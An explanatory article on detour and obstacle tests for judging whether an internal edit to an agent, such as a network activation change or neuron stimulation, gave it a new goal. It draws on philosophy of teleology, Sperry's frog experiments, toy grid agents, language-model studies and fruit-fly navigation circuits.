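# Detour and obstacle tests of whether an internal edit changed an agent's goal

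## Reaching the same end by different routes as a sign of a goal

Detour and obstacle tests check whether an agent is pursuing a particular goal. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a rat, a fruit fly, a robot, or an artificial neural network playing a game. The experimenter blocks the usual route to the supposed goal, leaves another route open, and watches what the agent does. Neuroscientists and AI researchers can now make an agent head toward a new place by stimulating part of a brain or overwriting numbers in a network. The same tests help determine whether the change gave the agent a new goal or only redirected its movements.

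The idea behind detour and obstacle tests is more than a century old. In 1890 the American psychologist William James compared iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly to a nearby magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card indefinitely and never go around its edge. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing is in his way, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way to her. The filings follow a fixed path, and whether it leads to the magnet depends on what happens to be in the way, whereas Romeo can change his path to reach a fixed end.

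In James's second pair of cases, air bubbles rising through water get stuck under an upturned jar, although moving down a short way to the rim would free them. A live frog in the same spot swims up, hits the glass, searches, then goes back down and gets out under the rim. The frog has to swim away from the air to reach it. Something that only ever moved closer to its end could not do this.

James took the choice of means to an end as the mark of a mind, which is a stronger claim than the test needs. He also reported that a headless frog with acid on its right knee wipes it off with its right foot, and that if that foot is cut off, the frog will often use its left foot instead. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes argued that mere machinery could not do this, since the trigger of one gun barrel does not fire the other barrel when its own is empty. James left open whether they were right. Either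 a spinal cord can have a modest sort of goal, or a switch to new means is weaker evidence of a goal than James's Romeo example suggests.

### Equifinality, persistence and plasticity

Three terms describe the behaviour that James had in mind. Equifinality is reaching the same end from different starts or by different routes. Persistence is returning to the course toward an end after being pushed off it. Plasticity is using a different means to the same end when the usual one is unavailable. A compass needle has persistence, because it swings back to north after a flick, but it lacks plasticity, because a pin in its path stops it from reaching north.

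Equifinality has had two different meanings, one of which comes from embryology. In the 1890s Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo and found that each could grow into a complete but smaller larva. Ludwig von Bertalanffy, the biologist who founded general systems theory, later extended the idea to open systems, which exchange matter with their surroundings and can settle into the same steady state from different initial conditions without having that state as a goal.

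In *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958), the social psychologist Fritz Heider used "equifinality" in a narrower sense to explain how people tell a person's action from a mere event. Stones falling down a mountainside will not change course to hit a hiker who has stepped behind a shelter, but a man who means to hit the hiker with a stone will walk around the shelter. In Heider's sense, the end stays constant because the person varies the means. A common end state alone, of the kind that interested Bertalanffy, is much weaker evidence of a goal.

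### What makes behaviour goal-directed

Philosophers and engineers in the middle of the twentieth century tried to turn these signs into a definition that did not rely on minds or on future events causing present ones. The British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), based his account on plasticity. He called behaviour plastic when it would reach the goal under more than one set of circumstances, so that different chains of causes could bring the goal about. He thought that talk of goals was most useful when an observer knows from past cases which circumstances lead to the goal but does not know the mechanism. An observer can check for plasticity from outside by varying the circumstances and seeing how many still lead to the goal.

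Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, had looked instead at the signals that steer behaviour. *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces their paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device for predicting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The 1943 paper counts behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the behaving thing reaches a definite relation in space or time to another object or event. A clock, however orderly, is not purposeful in this sense because its movement tends toward no final condition. The paper reserves the term "teleological" for purposeful behaviour under negative feedback, where the margin of error between the thing's present state and the goal controls what it does next, as in a target-seeking torpedo.

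They allowed that some purposeful behaviour gets no feedback while it is under way. A frog strikes at a fly so quickly that signals from its eye could hardly reach the muscles in time to alter the strike. The frog needs to see the fly beforehand, and then completes the movement without visual feedback.

Feedback explains persistence far better than it explains detours. Consider a torpedo that always turns toward the noise of a ship. If a wave knocks it off course, the error grows and the torpedo turns back. But it will run into a breakwater that stands between it and the ship, because the error signal points through the wall. To get around an obstacle, an agent also needs knowledge of the layout, a habit of searching, or at least a second thing to try.

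Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, explained goal-directedness by how a system's parts compensate for one another. His stock example was the water content of the blood, which stays near 90 per cent. When it rises or falls, the kidneys adjust how fast they remove water and the muscles adjust how fast they release it, which restores the level. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, notes that Nagel wanted a definition that would cover people, organisms incapable of having intentions, and machines. Nagel required both plasticity and persistence, but his definition admitted an awkward case because he counted reaching the goal from different starting positions as plasticity, as well as reaching it by alternative paths.

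### The ball in the bowl

A ball released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, and it returns there if pushed. It shows equifinality, persistence and, as Nagel defined the word, plasticity, yet hardly anyone would say that reaching the bottom is the ball's goal. Nagel saw that if such cases counted as goal-directed, so would nearly every process that restores an equilibrium, and the concept would no longer distinguish goal-directed processes from others.

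Nagel replied by adding a condition, which Okasha calls "somewhat obscure". The variables that govern a goal-directed system must be independent, or "orthogonal" in Nagel's term, meaning that within limits any value of one can occur with any value of the others. A steam engine with a Watt governor meets this condition. The governor is a pair of spinning arms that spread as the engine speeds up and throttle the steam. When it is disconnected, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. Only the linkage ties the two together, and it gives the engine a speed to return to. A ball in a bowl does not meet the condition, because the pull toward the bottom follows from the ball's position by the ordinary laws of mechanics, so the disturbance and the correction could never vary separately.

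Does this work? Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, takes the condition apart by asking which variables have to be independent, and every answer he tries goes wrong:

- If any two variables will do, then a pendulum hanging from a rubber band gets in. Its length changes with the temperature, which is independent of gravity, and it is no more goal-directed than a pendulum on a string.
- If there must be two independent restoring forces, as with the kidneys and the muscles, then a steel bob swinging above a magnet gets in. Gravity and magnetism both pull it back.
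- If the restoring forces must also coordinate with each other, the blood falls out. The kidneys and the muscles each respond to the water level and not to one another.
- If the disturbing forces must be independent of the restoring forces, most genuine cases fall out, since matching a push with a counter-push is exactly what a working goal-directed system does.

Nagel's last version makes an exception for the balance that the system itself brings about, so the engine's governor counts as goal-directed again. Bedau replies that a ball in a bowl then counts too. If someone shatters the bowl or slices off its sides, a ball that rolls away no longer returns, so the bowl's structure was producing the balance, just as the linkage does in the engine. Requiring longer and more roundabout causal connections does not exclude such cases either, because one can always build a more elaborate pendulum.

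So the reply fails as a definition. A governor does seem to correct errors in some way that a curved surface does not, but the condition was supposed to specify that difference. Bedau thinks the missing ingredient is value. On his view, if a creature kept its balance with an organ that worked like a ball in a bowl, the organ would belong to a goal-directed system because its behaviour would benefit the creature, even though its mechanics would be the same as the ball's. He may be right about the concept, but an experimenter cannot tell from the path an agent takes whether its behaviour does any good.

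If a ridge is glued across the side of the bowl, the ball will come to rest behind it. The ball will never climb away from the bottom in order to reach it, whereas James's frog swam down in order to get up. An obstacle can therefore distinguish the ball from the frog without a settled definition of a goal. The test is imperfect, because water flows around a boulder and anything that moves at random will eventually get past a small barrier. Passing a single easy detour is thus fairly weak evidence of a goal, and the evidence gets stronger as the detours become more varied and require longer moves in the wrong direction.

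### Goals that are not there

Israel Scheffler, another American philosopher, raised a different problem in "Thoughts on Teleology" (1959). A cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole is plainly after a mouse. But if purposeful behaviour means moving toward a definite relation with another object, guided by signals from it, then the cat's behaviour has no purpose, because there is no mouse to move toward or receive signals from. The same would be true of people searching for the fountain of youth.

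Extending the definition to cover what would have happened does not single out the mouse as the cat's goal. The cat would have caught a mouse had there been one, but it would also have ended up with cream if someone had slid a saucer of it out of the hole, and it was not waiting for cream. The observer has to choose the right imaginary cases, and it is hard to see how to do that without already knowing what the cat was after.

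The more common answer places the cause inside the agent. On what Nagel called the intentional view, as Okasha describes it, a goal-directed action is caused by the agent's intention to bring the goal about, which exists before the action even if the goal is never achieved. Nagel thought this useless as a general account, since a tadpole turning into a frog has no intentions. The biologist Ernst Mayr gave an answer that covers more cases. He held that an evolved program, present from the start, encodes the endpoint and guides the process toward it. Okasha has doubts about the notion of a genetic program, but he also points out that one of Nagel's objections to Mayr fails. Nagel objected that observers cannot see the program when they judge that something is goal-directed, but this concerns how people find out about goals and doesn't settle what a goal is.

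This old dispute matters for experiments on edited agents. If behaviour depends on an inner state that represents the goal, an experimenter might be able to change that state without changing the outside world. The new target could be an empty spot on the floor. An agent that went round a wall to reach it could not be following signals from the target, because nothing there would emit any.

### Changing an agent from the inside

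A policy is the rule an agent uses to turn what it observes into actions. In a network that plays a maze game, the policy usually takes a picture of the maze and assigns a probability to each move, such as 0.7 to up and 0.1 to left. Training produces this rule by adjusting the network's parameters, a long list of stored numbers, until the network plays well.

An activation is a number that a neural network computes while processing an input. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by some of the network's parameters, adds up the results and passes a number on. The parameters are fixed once training is over, but the activations are different for every picture. Some activations may carry information that a person would recognise, such as where the cheese is.

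An internal edit is a change made directly to an agent's internal state or parameters, not to its surroundings or instructions. Examples are overwriting an activation while a network is running and switching on a group of neurons in a rat. Moving the rat's food changes its surroundings, so it is not an internal edit. The edited target is the place, object or outcome that the edit is meant to make the agent pursue. An edit achieves retargeting if it makes the agent head for a different target.

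Suppose an agent starts in the middle of an open grid and normally walks to the top right corner. After an edit, it instead walks left, straight to a square five steps away that the experimenter chose in advance. At least two different changes would produce this path. The edit might have made the agent more likely to move left whatever it sees. Or it might have given the chosen square the role that the corner used to have in the agent's processing, while leaving the agent's ability to find routes intact. We can't tell these changes apart on the open grid, so the walk alone doesn't show that the agent has a new goal.

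An agent pursuing the chosen square and one merely pushed to the left behave differently once the experimenter changes the situation. If they start to the left of the square, the pushed agent walks away from it, whereas the agent pursuing it turns round. If the experimenter moves them two rows down partway through the trip, the pushed agent carries on along the wrong row. If a wall blocks the direct route but has a gap further along, the pushed agent stands against the wall. Even these trials may not rule out a belief edit, which changes where the agent takes itself or its goal to be, not what it pursues. The experiments on fruit flies face this problem directly.

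Rosenblueth and colleagues made a similar distinction for brains in 1943. They argued that when someone decides to pick up a glass of water and drink, the person selects the purpose and the muscles follow automatically. An experimenter who stimulates the motor regions of the cortex "trips efferent, 'output' pathways, but does not trip a purpose". On this view, an arm that swings toward a glass because of stimulation is not thereby reaching for it. They used this to explain why physiologists had learned so little from stimulating the cortex, but they reported no experiment in which anyone moved the glass to see whether the arm would follow. Their argument still holds as a warning against inferring a purpose from a first movement.

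### Sperry's misdirected animals

A redirected reflex is a response that an edit has pointed in a new direction and that does not adjust when it misses its target. The standard example comes from Roger Sperry, an American neurobiologist who operated on the eyes of amphibians and fish. In these animals, a severed optic nerve grows back. According to Weiler (1961), when Sperry rotated the eye by 180 degrees, the regrowing fibres connected to the brain according to their original place in the eye. The animals could see separate objects, but they aimed their reactions in the wrong direction.

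Looking back in 1957, Sperry wrote that the inversion always matched the eyeball's position in its socket and persisted without functional correction. A similar experiment found that the animal sought a lure in the opposite direction in every quarter of its visual field. Turning the eye back to its normal position restored normal reactions.

Sperry's 1957 account also describes an operation separate from the eye rotations, in which he cut a frog's optic nerves where they cross and rejoined them so that each eye fed the wrong side of the brain. When a fly moved within view of the frog's left eye, the frog struck at the corresponding point on the right. This error also persisted indefinitely, with no sign that experience corrected it. Operations on other parts of the body gave similar results. Nancy Miner cut a flap of skin from the trunk of a larval frog, turned it round and grafted it back,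 and the grown frog scratched its belly when she tickled its back. Rats with crossed leg nerves pulled away the left foot when the right one was shocked, and prolonged retraining did not correct this.

Sperry wanted to know whether experience or growth wires the nervous system, and he concluded that growth lays down most of the circuits. Leon Stone and George Székely strengthened the case by transplanting eyes in embryos before the eyes had begun to work, which produced the same inverted vision. Although Sperry was not studying goals, his frogs are a caution against inferring a new goal from an agent's brisk movement toward a new place. The misdirected strike is aimed at a definite point that depends on where the fly is, so an observer who knew nothing of the surgery might well guess that the frog was hunting something on its right. Watching a hundred more strikes would not help. The strike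 is recognizable as a reflex because missing the fly makes no difference to the frog's next attempt.

The frog's failure to correct a strike in mid-air proves little, because on Rosenblueth and colleagues' account even a healthy frog has no time to. Its failure to adjust from one strike to the next is more telling, but even that does not show that the frog has no goal. It may still be after the fly and have bad information about where the fly is, in which case the operation changed something closer to a belief than to a target. James's headless frog, meanwhile, switched to the other foot when it lost one. Frogs can apparently change which leg they wipe with but not where they take a fly to be, so a test of one response under one kind of disturbance cannot replace a test of the whole animal.

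## How a detour test of an edited agent is built and scored

To test an edited agent, an experimenter has to say in advance where the edit should send it and what a mere reflex would do instead. The experimenter then needs layouts in which the two would end up in different places. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Name the edited target, and list the redirected reflexes that could also explain a first move toward it.
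2. Choose layouts in which the target and the reflexes predict different endings.
3. Measure the unedited baseline, which is how often the same agent, without the edit, reaches a real goal in the same place and layout.
4. Apply the edit.
5. Change the routes, usually by closing the direct one.
6. Score whether the agent arrives, how long its path is compared with the shortest open one, and what it does when it gets there.

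The target has to be named before the test because, wherever an agent ends up, someone can describe it as having meant to go there. A target chosen afterwards therefore proves very little. The list of reflexes matters just as much, because the experimenter can only design a layout to test explanations they have thought of.

Closing a route helps distinguish a changed goal from a redirected reflex. An agent with a goal combines that goal with whatever it learns about its surroundings, including a new wall, whereas a redirected reflex doesn't use this information. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) calls this ability to combine goals with new information perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour.

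The score should include path length because random wandering seldom produces a path close to the shortest open one. It should also include behaviour on arrival, because an agent can cross the target square on its way to somewhere else. For example, a rat that normally digs for food at the end of a run should also dig at the edited target.

The unedited agent must also be able to cope with the change. *Discovering Agents* describes a heater that someone alters so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat would not adapt, so it is not an agent under the paper's definition. Most agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, would also need retraining before they changed their policy. If an experimenter swapped the left and right controls of a maze-playing network, the network would probably fail with or without the edit, so its failure would not be evidence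 about the edit.

### Three agents on a 5×5 grid

On a five-by-five grid, (3,2) means the third column from the left and the second row from the bottom. The agent starts at (1,3), the edited target is (5,3), and the episode ends when the agent reaches the target. The edges of the grid block movement like walls. Agent A always moves right. Agent B moves right but steps up whenever something blocks it. Agent C takes the shortest open path to the target.

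| Layout | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (i) Open | Arrives in 4 moves | Arrives in 4 moves | Arrives in 4 moves |
| (ii) Wall at (3,3) | Stuck at (2,3) | Stuck at (5,5) | Arrives in 6 moves |
| (iii) Pocket of walls at (2,2), (2,4), (3,2), (3,3), (3,4) | Stuck at (2,3) | Stuck at (2,3) | Arrives in 8 moves |
| (iv) Open, start moved to (1,1) | Stuck at (5,1) | Arrives in 6 moves | Arrives in 6 moves |

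A reflex can pass a test that changes only where the agent starts. B's rule does not include the target square, (5,3), yet in layouts (i) and (iv) B reaches it from two different starts, in the fewest possible moves both times. From (1,1), B moves along the bottom row to the right-hand edge, then climbs towards the top corner and happens to cross the target on the way. An experimenter who used only these two layouts would wrongly conclude that B is pursuing (5,3).

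B's success also depends on the episode ending on arrival. If the trial continued, B would climb to (5,5) in both layouts, whereas C would stay where it was. Starting at (1,5) would also have distinguished B from C, because from there B moves along the top row and gets stuck in the corner, while C comes down to the target.

The pocket in layout (iii) opens toward the start, so the obvious first step leads into a dead end. C has to begin by moving two rows up or down, which takes it from four squares away to six. Layout (iii) also shows why the score includes path length. An agent that heads right and, when blocked, follows the wall until it is back on row 3 will still reach the goal, but it enters the pocket and has to back out, so it takes 10 moves instead of 8.

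### When the route closes and how long the edit lasts

A wall can be present from the start or appear while the agent is walking, and only the second kind shows whether the agent still uses the target to choose its moves after it sets off. Suppose agent D works out the shortest open path at the start and then carries out the moves without looking again. D scores exactly as C does on all four layouts. But if the experimenter starts with the open grid and adds a wall at (3,3) once the agent reaches (2,3), D keeps pushing against the wall, while C goes round it and still arrives in 6 moves. If the whole pocket appears when C is at (2,3), C has to step back to the start before going round, and arrives in 10 moves.

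If a policy has no memory and receives a picture of the whole grid before every move, a wall that appears when the agent is at (2,3) has the same effect as a new trial that starts at (2,3) with the wall already in place. When the wall appears does matter for animals and for networks that carry information from one step to the next.

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) disturbed unedited language models in the middle of a task. The models stacked virtual blocks by typing commands. In one task, the program had a 20% chance of replacing each command with a random one, and it sometimes added an irrelevant Wikipedia excerpt to its reply. In another, a tower fell after reaching a set height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Rebuilding the tower shows persistence but not plasticity, since the old method works just as well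 the second time. Everitt and colleagues also warn, about a related measure, that language models can get stuck repeating the same output, so counting repeated attempts isn't enough to distinguish that from determination.

The experimenter also has to decide how long the edit lasts. A network without memory computes its activations afresh at every step, so an edit at one step changes only one move, and the agent then turns back toward its old goal. The experimenter therefore has to keep reapplying the edit. This makes a reflex harder to exclude, because an edit that adds a strong push to the right at every step will turn almost any agent into agent A. If the experimenter recalculates the edit whenever a wall is added, the edit may also accidentally give the agent the experimenter's knowledge of the way round, so the safest edit depends only on the target.

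With an animal, or a network that has memory, the experimenter can switch the edit off halfway. If the agent carries on to the new target, the edit has changed something the agent stores. If it turns back, it may still have been pursuing the new target for as long as the edit lasted.

Detour tests are awkward to apply to language models. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied models writing programs with several subtasks, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. In a coding model with 32 billion parameters, they found 122 attention heads whose outputs carried the next subtask. Attention heads are the components that bring information from earlier text to the current position. When the researchers copied these outputs into a run in a different programming language, the model wrote code for the same operation in that language in up to 96% of cases.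 This is a kind of plasticity, because the model had to write different text to carry out the same operation.

A model of this type can't carry an internal state through a long stretch of text, because each transfer to a later word uses up one of a limited number of layers. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that it instead keeps re-reading the goal from the instructions, compares it with the work done so far, and pursues what remains. If they are right, a single edit should soon wear off, because the instructions still contain the old goal. They therefore kept intervening on the selected heads while the model wrote. They could also redirect the model to a different subtask partway through by controlling what those heads read from the instructions. But they note that models of this size do not reliably get past planted obstacles, which would make a failed obstacle test hard to interpret.

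### How competence changes the evidence

An agent can fail a detour because it lacks the goal or because it is bad at detours. The unedited baseline helps to separate these explanations, and a likelihood ratio shows how much it helps. The ratio is the probability of a result if the agent is pursuing the edited target, divided by its probability if the agent has only a redirected reflex. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the agent is pursuing the edited target.

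Suppose the reflex misses the target in 90% of trials. If the unedited agent reaches its target in 95% of trials, an agent with a new goal should miss 5% of the time, so one failure has a likelihood ratio (new goal to reflex) of 0.05/0.90, or about 0.06, which is strong evidence for the reflex. If the baseline is 60%, the ratio is 0.40/0.90, or about 0.44, which is rather weak evidence. The ratio for a success depends less on the baseline. It is 0.95/0.10 = 9.5 with the 95% baseline and 0.60/0.10 = 6 with the 60% baseline.

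The same results can count for or against a goal, depending on the agent's baseline. If an agent passes one detour and fails another, the product of the two ratios is 0.53 with a baseline of 95%, which counts against a goal. With a baseline of 60%, the product is 2.7, which counts in favour of one.

Multiplying like this is valid only when the trials are independent under each explanation. Agent B will reach the target from (1,1) every time, so ten successes from there give no more evidence than one, and even one does not help rule out B. Ten different layouts give far more evidence than ten repeats. The calculation also assumes that the edit does not make the agent less competent. An edit that damages a network might make it fail far more often than expected from the baseline, even if it has acquired the new goal. One check is to apply an edit of the same kind that should leave the right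 move unchanged, and see whether the agent still makes that move.

Everitt and colleagues correct their score for competence. They subtract the average performance of random choice from the agent's average performance, then divide by the gap between random choice and the best the agent could do with full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means no better than chance. In a detour test, the unedited agent's performance can stand in for that best performance. If random movement reaches the target in 10% of trials and the edited agent reaches it in 50%, the score is 0.8 if the unedited agent reaches it in 60% of trials and 0.47 if the unedited agent reaches it in 95%.

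In one study, researchers estimated each model's abilities by testing them separately. For instance, they asked a model to work out the height of a single block from noisy measurements, then simulated how tall a tower it would build if it made errors of the same size. All the models took fewer measurements when the height was only a step toward building something. An agent can therefore perform below its ability and still have the goal, so a lower score than the unedited baseline doesn't by itself show that an edit removed the goal.

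Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared a goal and a reflex as explanations of whole paths on a grid containing four coloured balloons. Their "device" picks each move from a table, using only its last move and the kind of square in front of it, roughly as agent B does. Their "agent" mostly makes the best move toward a balloon. They started with equal odds on the two explanations and updated them by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence.

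A path that turned at each wall was classified as a device. A direct run to the magenta balloon favoured the agent explanation by about 940 to 1. A wasteful path to the blue balloon, which took 66 steps instead of 36, favoured it by nearly 100,000 to 1, because the balloon was so hard to reach that a simple table explained the path badly. So a long path doesn't refute a goal if the detour is difficult enough. The result depends on which explanations are compared. Orseau and colleagues compared four goals with one family of tables, and a more sophisticated reflex outside that family could have explained the paths better.

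### A language model's baseline

Arghal, Chen and colleagues measured something close to an unedited baseline in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, a text grid showing all the walls and the goal, and had it choose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15, and from fully open to mazes with no circular paths. For each combination of size and wall density, they made ten random grids and ran the model ten times on each, stopping each run at 1.5 times the shortest path's length.

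The share of moves that were optimal fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% with no added walls to 66.6% in the densest mazes. These figures count moves rather than arrivals, so they can't be used directly in the likelihood calculation. They still matter for choosing layouts, because adding walls rules out more reflexes but also makes the unedited agent less reliable, so a failure is weaker evidence. In the best layouts, the listed reflexes fail but the unedited agent is still nearly perfect.

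Fetching a key may come close to this. When the model had to collect a key to get past a locked door, it reached the goal in 100% of runs. An agent that only tended to move in some direction would rarely do that. Arghal and colleagues also reflected, rotated and transposed the grids and swapped the start with the goal, and found no significant change in performance. Agent A would fail most of these versions.

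The model less reliably ignored a key it did not need. With the door gone, it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. When the key lay on one of two equally short paths, the model picked it up in 67.3% of runs, although an agent indifferent to the key might take that path about half the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. Placing an edited target next to an attractive object is therefore a poor choice, because the agent might go there for the object.

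Whether the agent can see the detour also matters. When Arghal and colleagues hid unexplored squares, GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls and headed for known dead ends. Even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger model, retraced its steps needlessly. An experimenter who hid the detour from such a model would learn little about its goal from its failure.

### What behaviour alone leaves open

In their ICML presentation, Arghal and colleagues call behaviour "an incomplete basis for goal attribution" because an agent may fail from lack of ability, and an agent that behaves as expected may have a different goal that the behaviour happens to serve. Comparison with an unedited baseline addresses the first problem fairly well but not the second. For example, an agent that goes to (5,3) by three different routes might be using the square as a stop on the way to something else.

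*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) gives a formal measure that scores behaviour by how well one can predict it by assuming it serves a given goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) criticise this measure in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They imagine a mouse in a grid where every move leads into a black hole. A mouse that wants the black hole behaves just like one that moves at random. A detour test with only one possible ending has the same problem, which a layout with other possible endings avoids.

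Their objection about how finely a goal is specified is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Likewise, if an agent reaches (5,3) in all four layouts, its goal may be that square or the right-hand end of row 3. Adding two columns to the grid would distinguish these goals by moving the end of the row to (7,3), but further descriptions would still fit. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure and only indicates how well a model fits the system. This seems to go further than the example supports, since a test can rule out agents A and B without settling the most precise description of C's goal.

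Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that knowing an agent's goal isn't enough to predict what it will do in new conditions. Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and whose goal is the best average outcome. Among ordinary patients, treatment 1 succeeds in 60% of cases and treatment 0 in 40%, and the AI has learned this correctly. Then the patients start taking a drug that fixes their blood pressure, which also affects the outcome. Depending on how the AI understands the causes, it might expect treatment 1 to do better under the drug, with success rates of 80% against 20%, or treatment 0 to do better, with 80% against 40%. Both understandings fit all the observations, so nobody can tell from past behaviour which treatment the AI will choose.

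Bellot and colleagues also prove that observers can sometimes use an agent's past behaviour to rule out certain choices. But an agent's behaviour on an open grid doesn't in general determine what it will do when a wall is added, so the experimenter has to run the trial with the wall.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, are more optimistic about experimenters who can choose the environment. They describe a goal by a reward function, which assigns a value to each state the agent can be in. In any single environment, many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, but each new environment excludes some of them, as layout (ii) excludes A and B. If the experimenter can freely change how moves lead from one state to another, a few environments are enough to identify the reward function, apart from the units and zero point of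 its scale. No environment can exclude an agent that values every state equally, because such an agent could do anything.

Their proof requires an agent that always acts optimally for its reward function. GPT-OSS-20B doesn't, and Arghal and colleagues doubt that the assumptions hold for language-model agents in general. They therefore supplemented the behavioural tests by looking inside the model.

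### Reading the model's map and trying to change it

Arghal and colleagues trained probes on GPT-OSS-20B. A probe is a small classifier trained to extract a piece of information from a network's activations. These probes classified whether a square held a wall, the agent, the goal or nothing. The better probe classified about 70% of squares correctly, and its top estimate of the goal's position was off by less than two squares on average.

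They then compared the model's moves with the best moves on the map the probe had decoded. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the decoded map. Those moves look more like the model competently pursuing the goal with a faulty map than like the model lacking the goal. But this is only a correlation, and the probe may have decoded information that the model did not use when choosing its moves.

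In preliminary experiments, the researchers tested this by intervening on the model's activations. They took pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, and copied activations from one run into the other. They used only pairs in which the two grids required different moves and the model got both right without copying. An inability to solve the grids therefore could not explain the results, just as it could not if the unedited baseline were 100%. Copying a single layer never changed the model's predicted move in any of 456 runs, even at the positions where the probes had decoded the map. Copying all the layers at once did change it. In a control where the right move was the same in both runs, the predicted move stayed the same in all 144 cases.

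Copying all layers worked only at the text of the grid or just before the model's answer. Copying at the text of the grid comes close to giving the model a different grid to read, and copying just before the answer comes close to copying the answer itself. Neither clearly gives the model a new goal. Arghal and colleagues copied whole activations rather than altering only the decoded position of the goal. They scored only the predicted next move, without letting the edited model continue to see whether it would reach the goal, and they closed no routes after the edit.

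## Fruit flies given a new heading

Arghal and colleagues copied a language model's activations, which moved its goal along with everything else it represented about the grid. In a fruit fly, different cells represent the direction the fly is facing and the direction it is trying to keep, so an experimenter can change either one without changing the other.

The fly's goal in these experiments is a compass direction, not a place. A warm, hungry fly that can see one distant landmark will often pick a direction, apparently at random, and walk that way for hundreds of body lengths, a behavior biologists call menotaxis. To study it, experimenters hold a fly in place above a small air-supported ball that rolls as the fly walks. Whenever the fly turns, a bright bar on a surrounding screen shifts, much as the sun seems to move around a person who turns.

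Green, Vijayan and colleagues (2019), in *A neural heading estimate is compared with an internal goal to guide oriented navigation*, used this set-up to show that flies actively keep a straight course. According to Rockefeller University's *Fruit flies find their way by setting navigational goals*, an account of the same work, a fly often kept the bar at one angle for tens of minutes. When the experimenters made the bar jump sideways, the fly slowed down and turned until the bar was back at that angle, and it turned harder after larger jumps. Weisman, Mohren and colleagues (2025), in *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks*, built a version of the set-up in which a fly can live for at least two weeks, fed on drops of sugar. Their flies kept a consistent goal angle even after twelve hours without a visual cue.

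### From compass to turn

EPG neurons, or compass neurons, carry the fly's estimate of its heading. They fill a ring-shaped structure in the middle of the brain, and one patch of high activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. The patch works like a compass needle, but each fly learns its own way of matching positions on the ring to positions of the bar.

FC2 neurons carry the fly's goal direction, the heading it is trying to keep. They lie in a neighbouring structure, the fan-shaped body, which is divided into columns from left to right. They also have a single patch of activity, and its position across the columns encodes the goal direction.

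PFL3 neurons receive both signals and produce the turn. There are 24 of them, and half send their output to the left side of the brain's steering region and half to the right. If the right half is more active, the fly tends to turn right. Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, recorded from these cells in walking flies and described each cell's firing rate with one formula:

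rate = f(cos(H − H_pref) + d · cos(G − G_pref))

H is the fly's heading and G is its goal. H_pref and G_pref are the heading and the goal that excite this cell most. The number d, estimated at 0.63, sets how much the goal counts relative to the heading. The function f converts the total into a firing rate, and it gets steeper as the total grows. The formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the averaged recordings but only about 30% of the moment-to-moment variation in single cells.

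Suppose a fly's goal is north. Of the two PFL3 cells that prefer that goal, the left-turning cell prefers a heading 67.5° to the right of north and the right-turning cell prefers one 67.5° to the left, based on the average offset in the wiring diagram. With the fitted values, both cells fire at about 32 spikes per second when the fly faces north, so their turning signals balance. If something turns the fly 30° to the right, the left-turning cell's firing rate rises to about 51 spikes per second, the right-turning cell's falls to about 15, and the fly turns left.

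A single pair of cells could hold only one heading, because the goal signal reaches both cells equally. The fly has twelve pairs, each with a different preferred goal. When the FC2 patch moves, it boosts a different pair. Because f is steeper at higher totals, that pair's difference between left and right then outweighs the others'.

*Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, published the same day by Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024) at a different laboratory, gave a similar account. They found that the right-turning PFL3 cells were most active when the fly pointed just to the left of its goal, and the left-turning cells when it pointed just to the right. They also noticed that the two sides balance both when the fly faces its goal and when it faces directly away, so a fly that steered only by comparing them could get stuck walking the wrong way.

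Real flies did not get stuck when the experimenters turned the virtual world by 180°. They turned at least as fast as they did after 90°. Westeinde and colleagues traced this to a related group of cells, PFL2, which are most active when the fly faces away from its goal. Stimulating these cells made flies slow down and turn, often in an unpredictable direction, which is enough to move a fly off the balance point so that the PFL3 cells can steer it. The experimenters inferred each fly's goal from its walking direction and did not try to change the goal.

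### Rotating the world and rotating the compass

When a fly walks steadily toward its goal, its heading and goal directions are the same, so it is unclear which cells carry which. Mussells Pires and colleagues separated the two directions by moving the bar 90° to one side, holding it there for two seconds, and then letting the fly control it again. The compass patch moved by about 90°, along with the fly's apparent heading, but the FC2 patch did not measurably move on average. In Rockefeller University's *How fruit flies control the brain's "steering wheel"*, Gaby Maimon, who leads the laboratory, compares this to walking uptown in Manhattan and being pulled round to face east, while something in your brain keeps track of north so that you can turn back.

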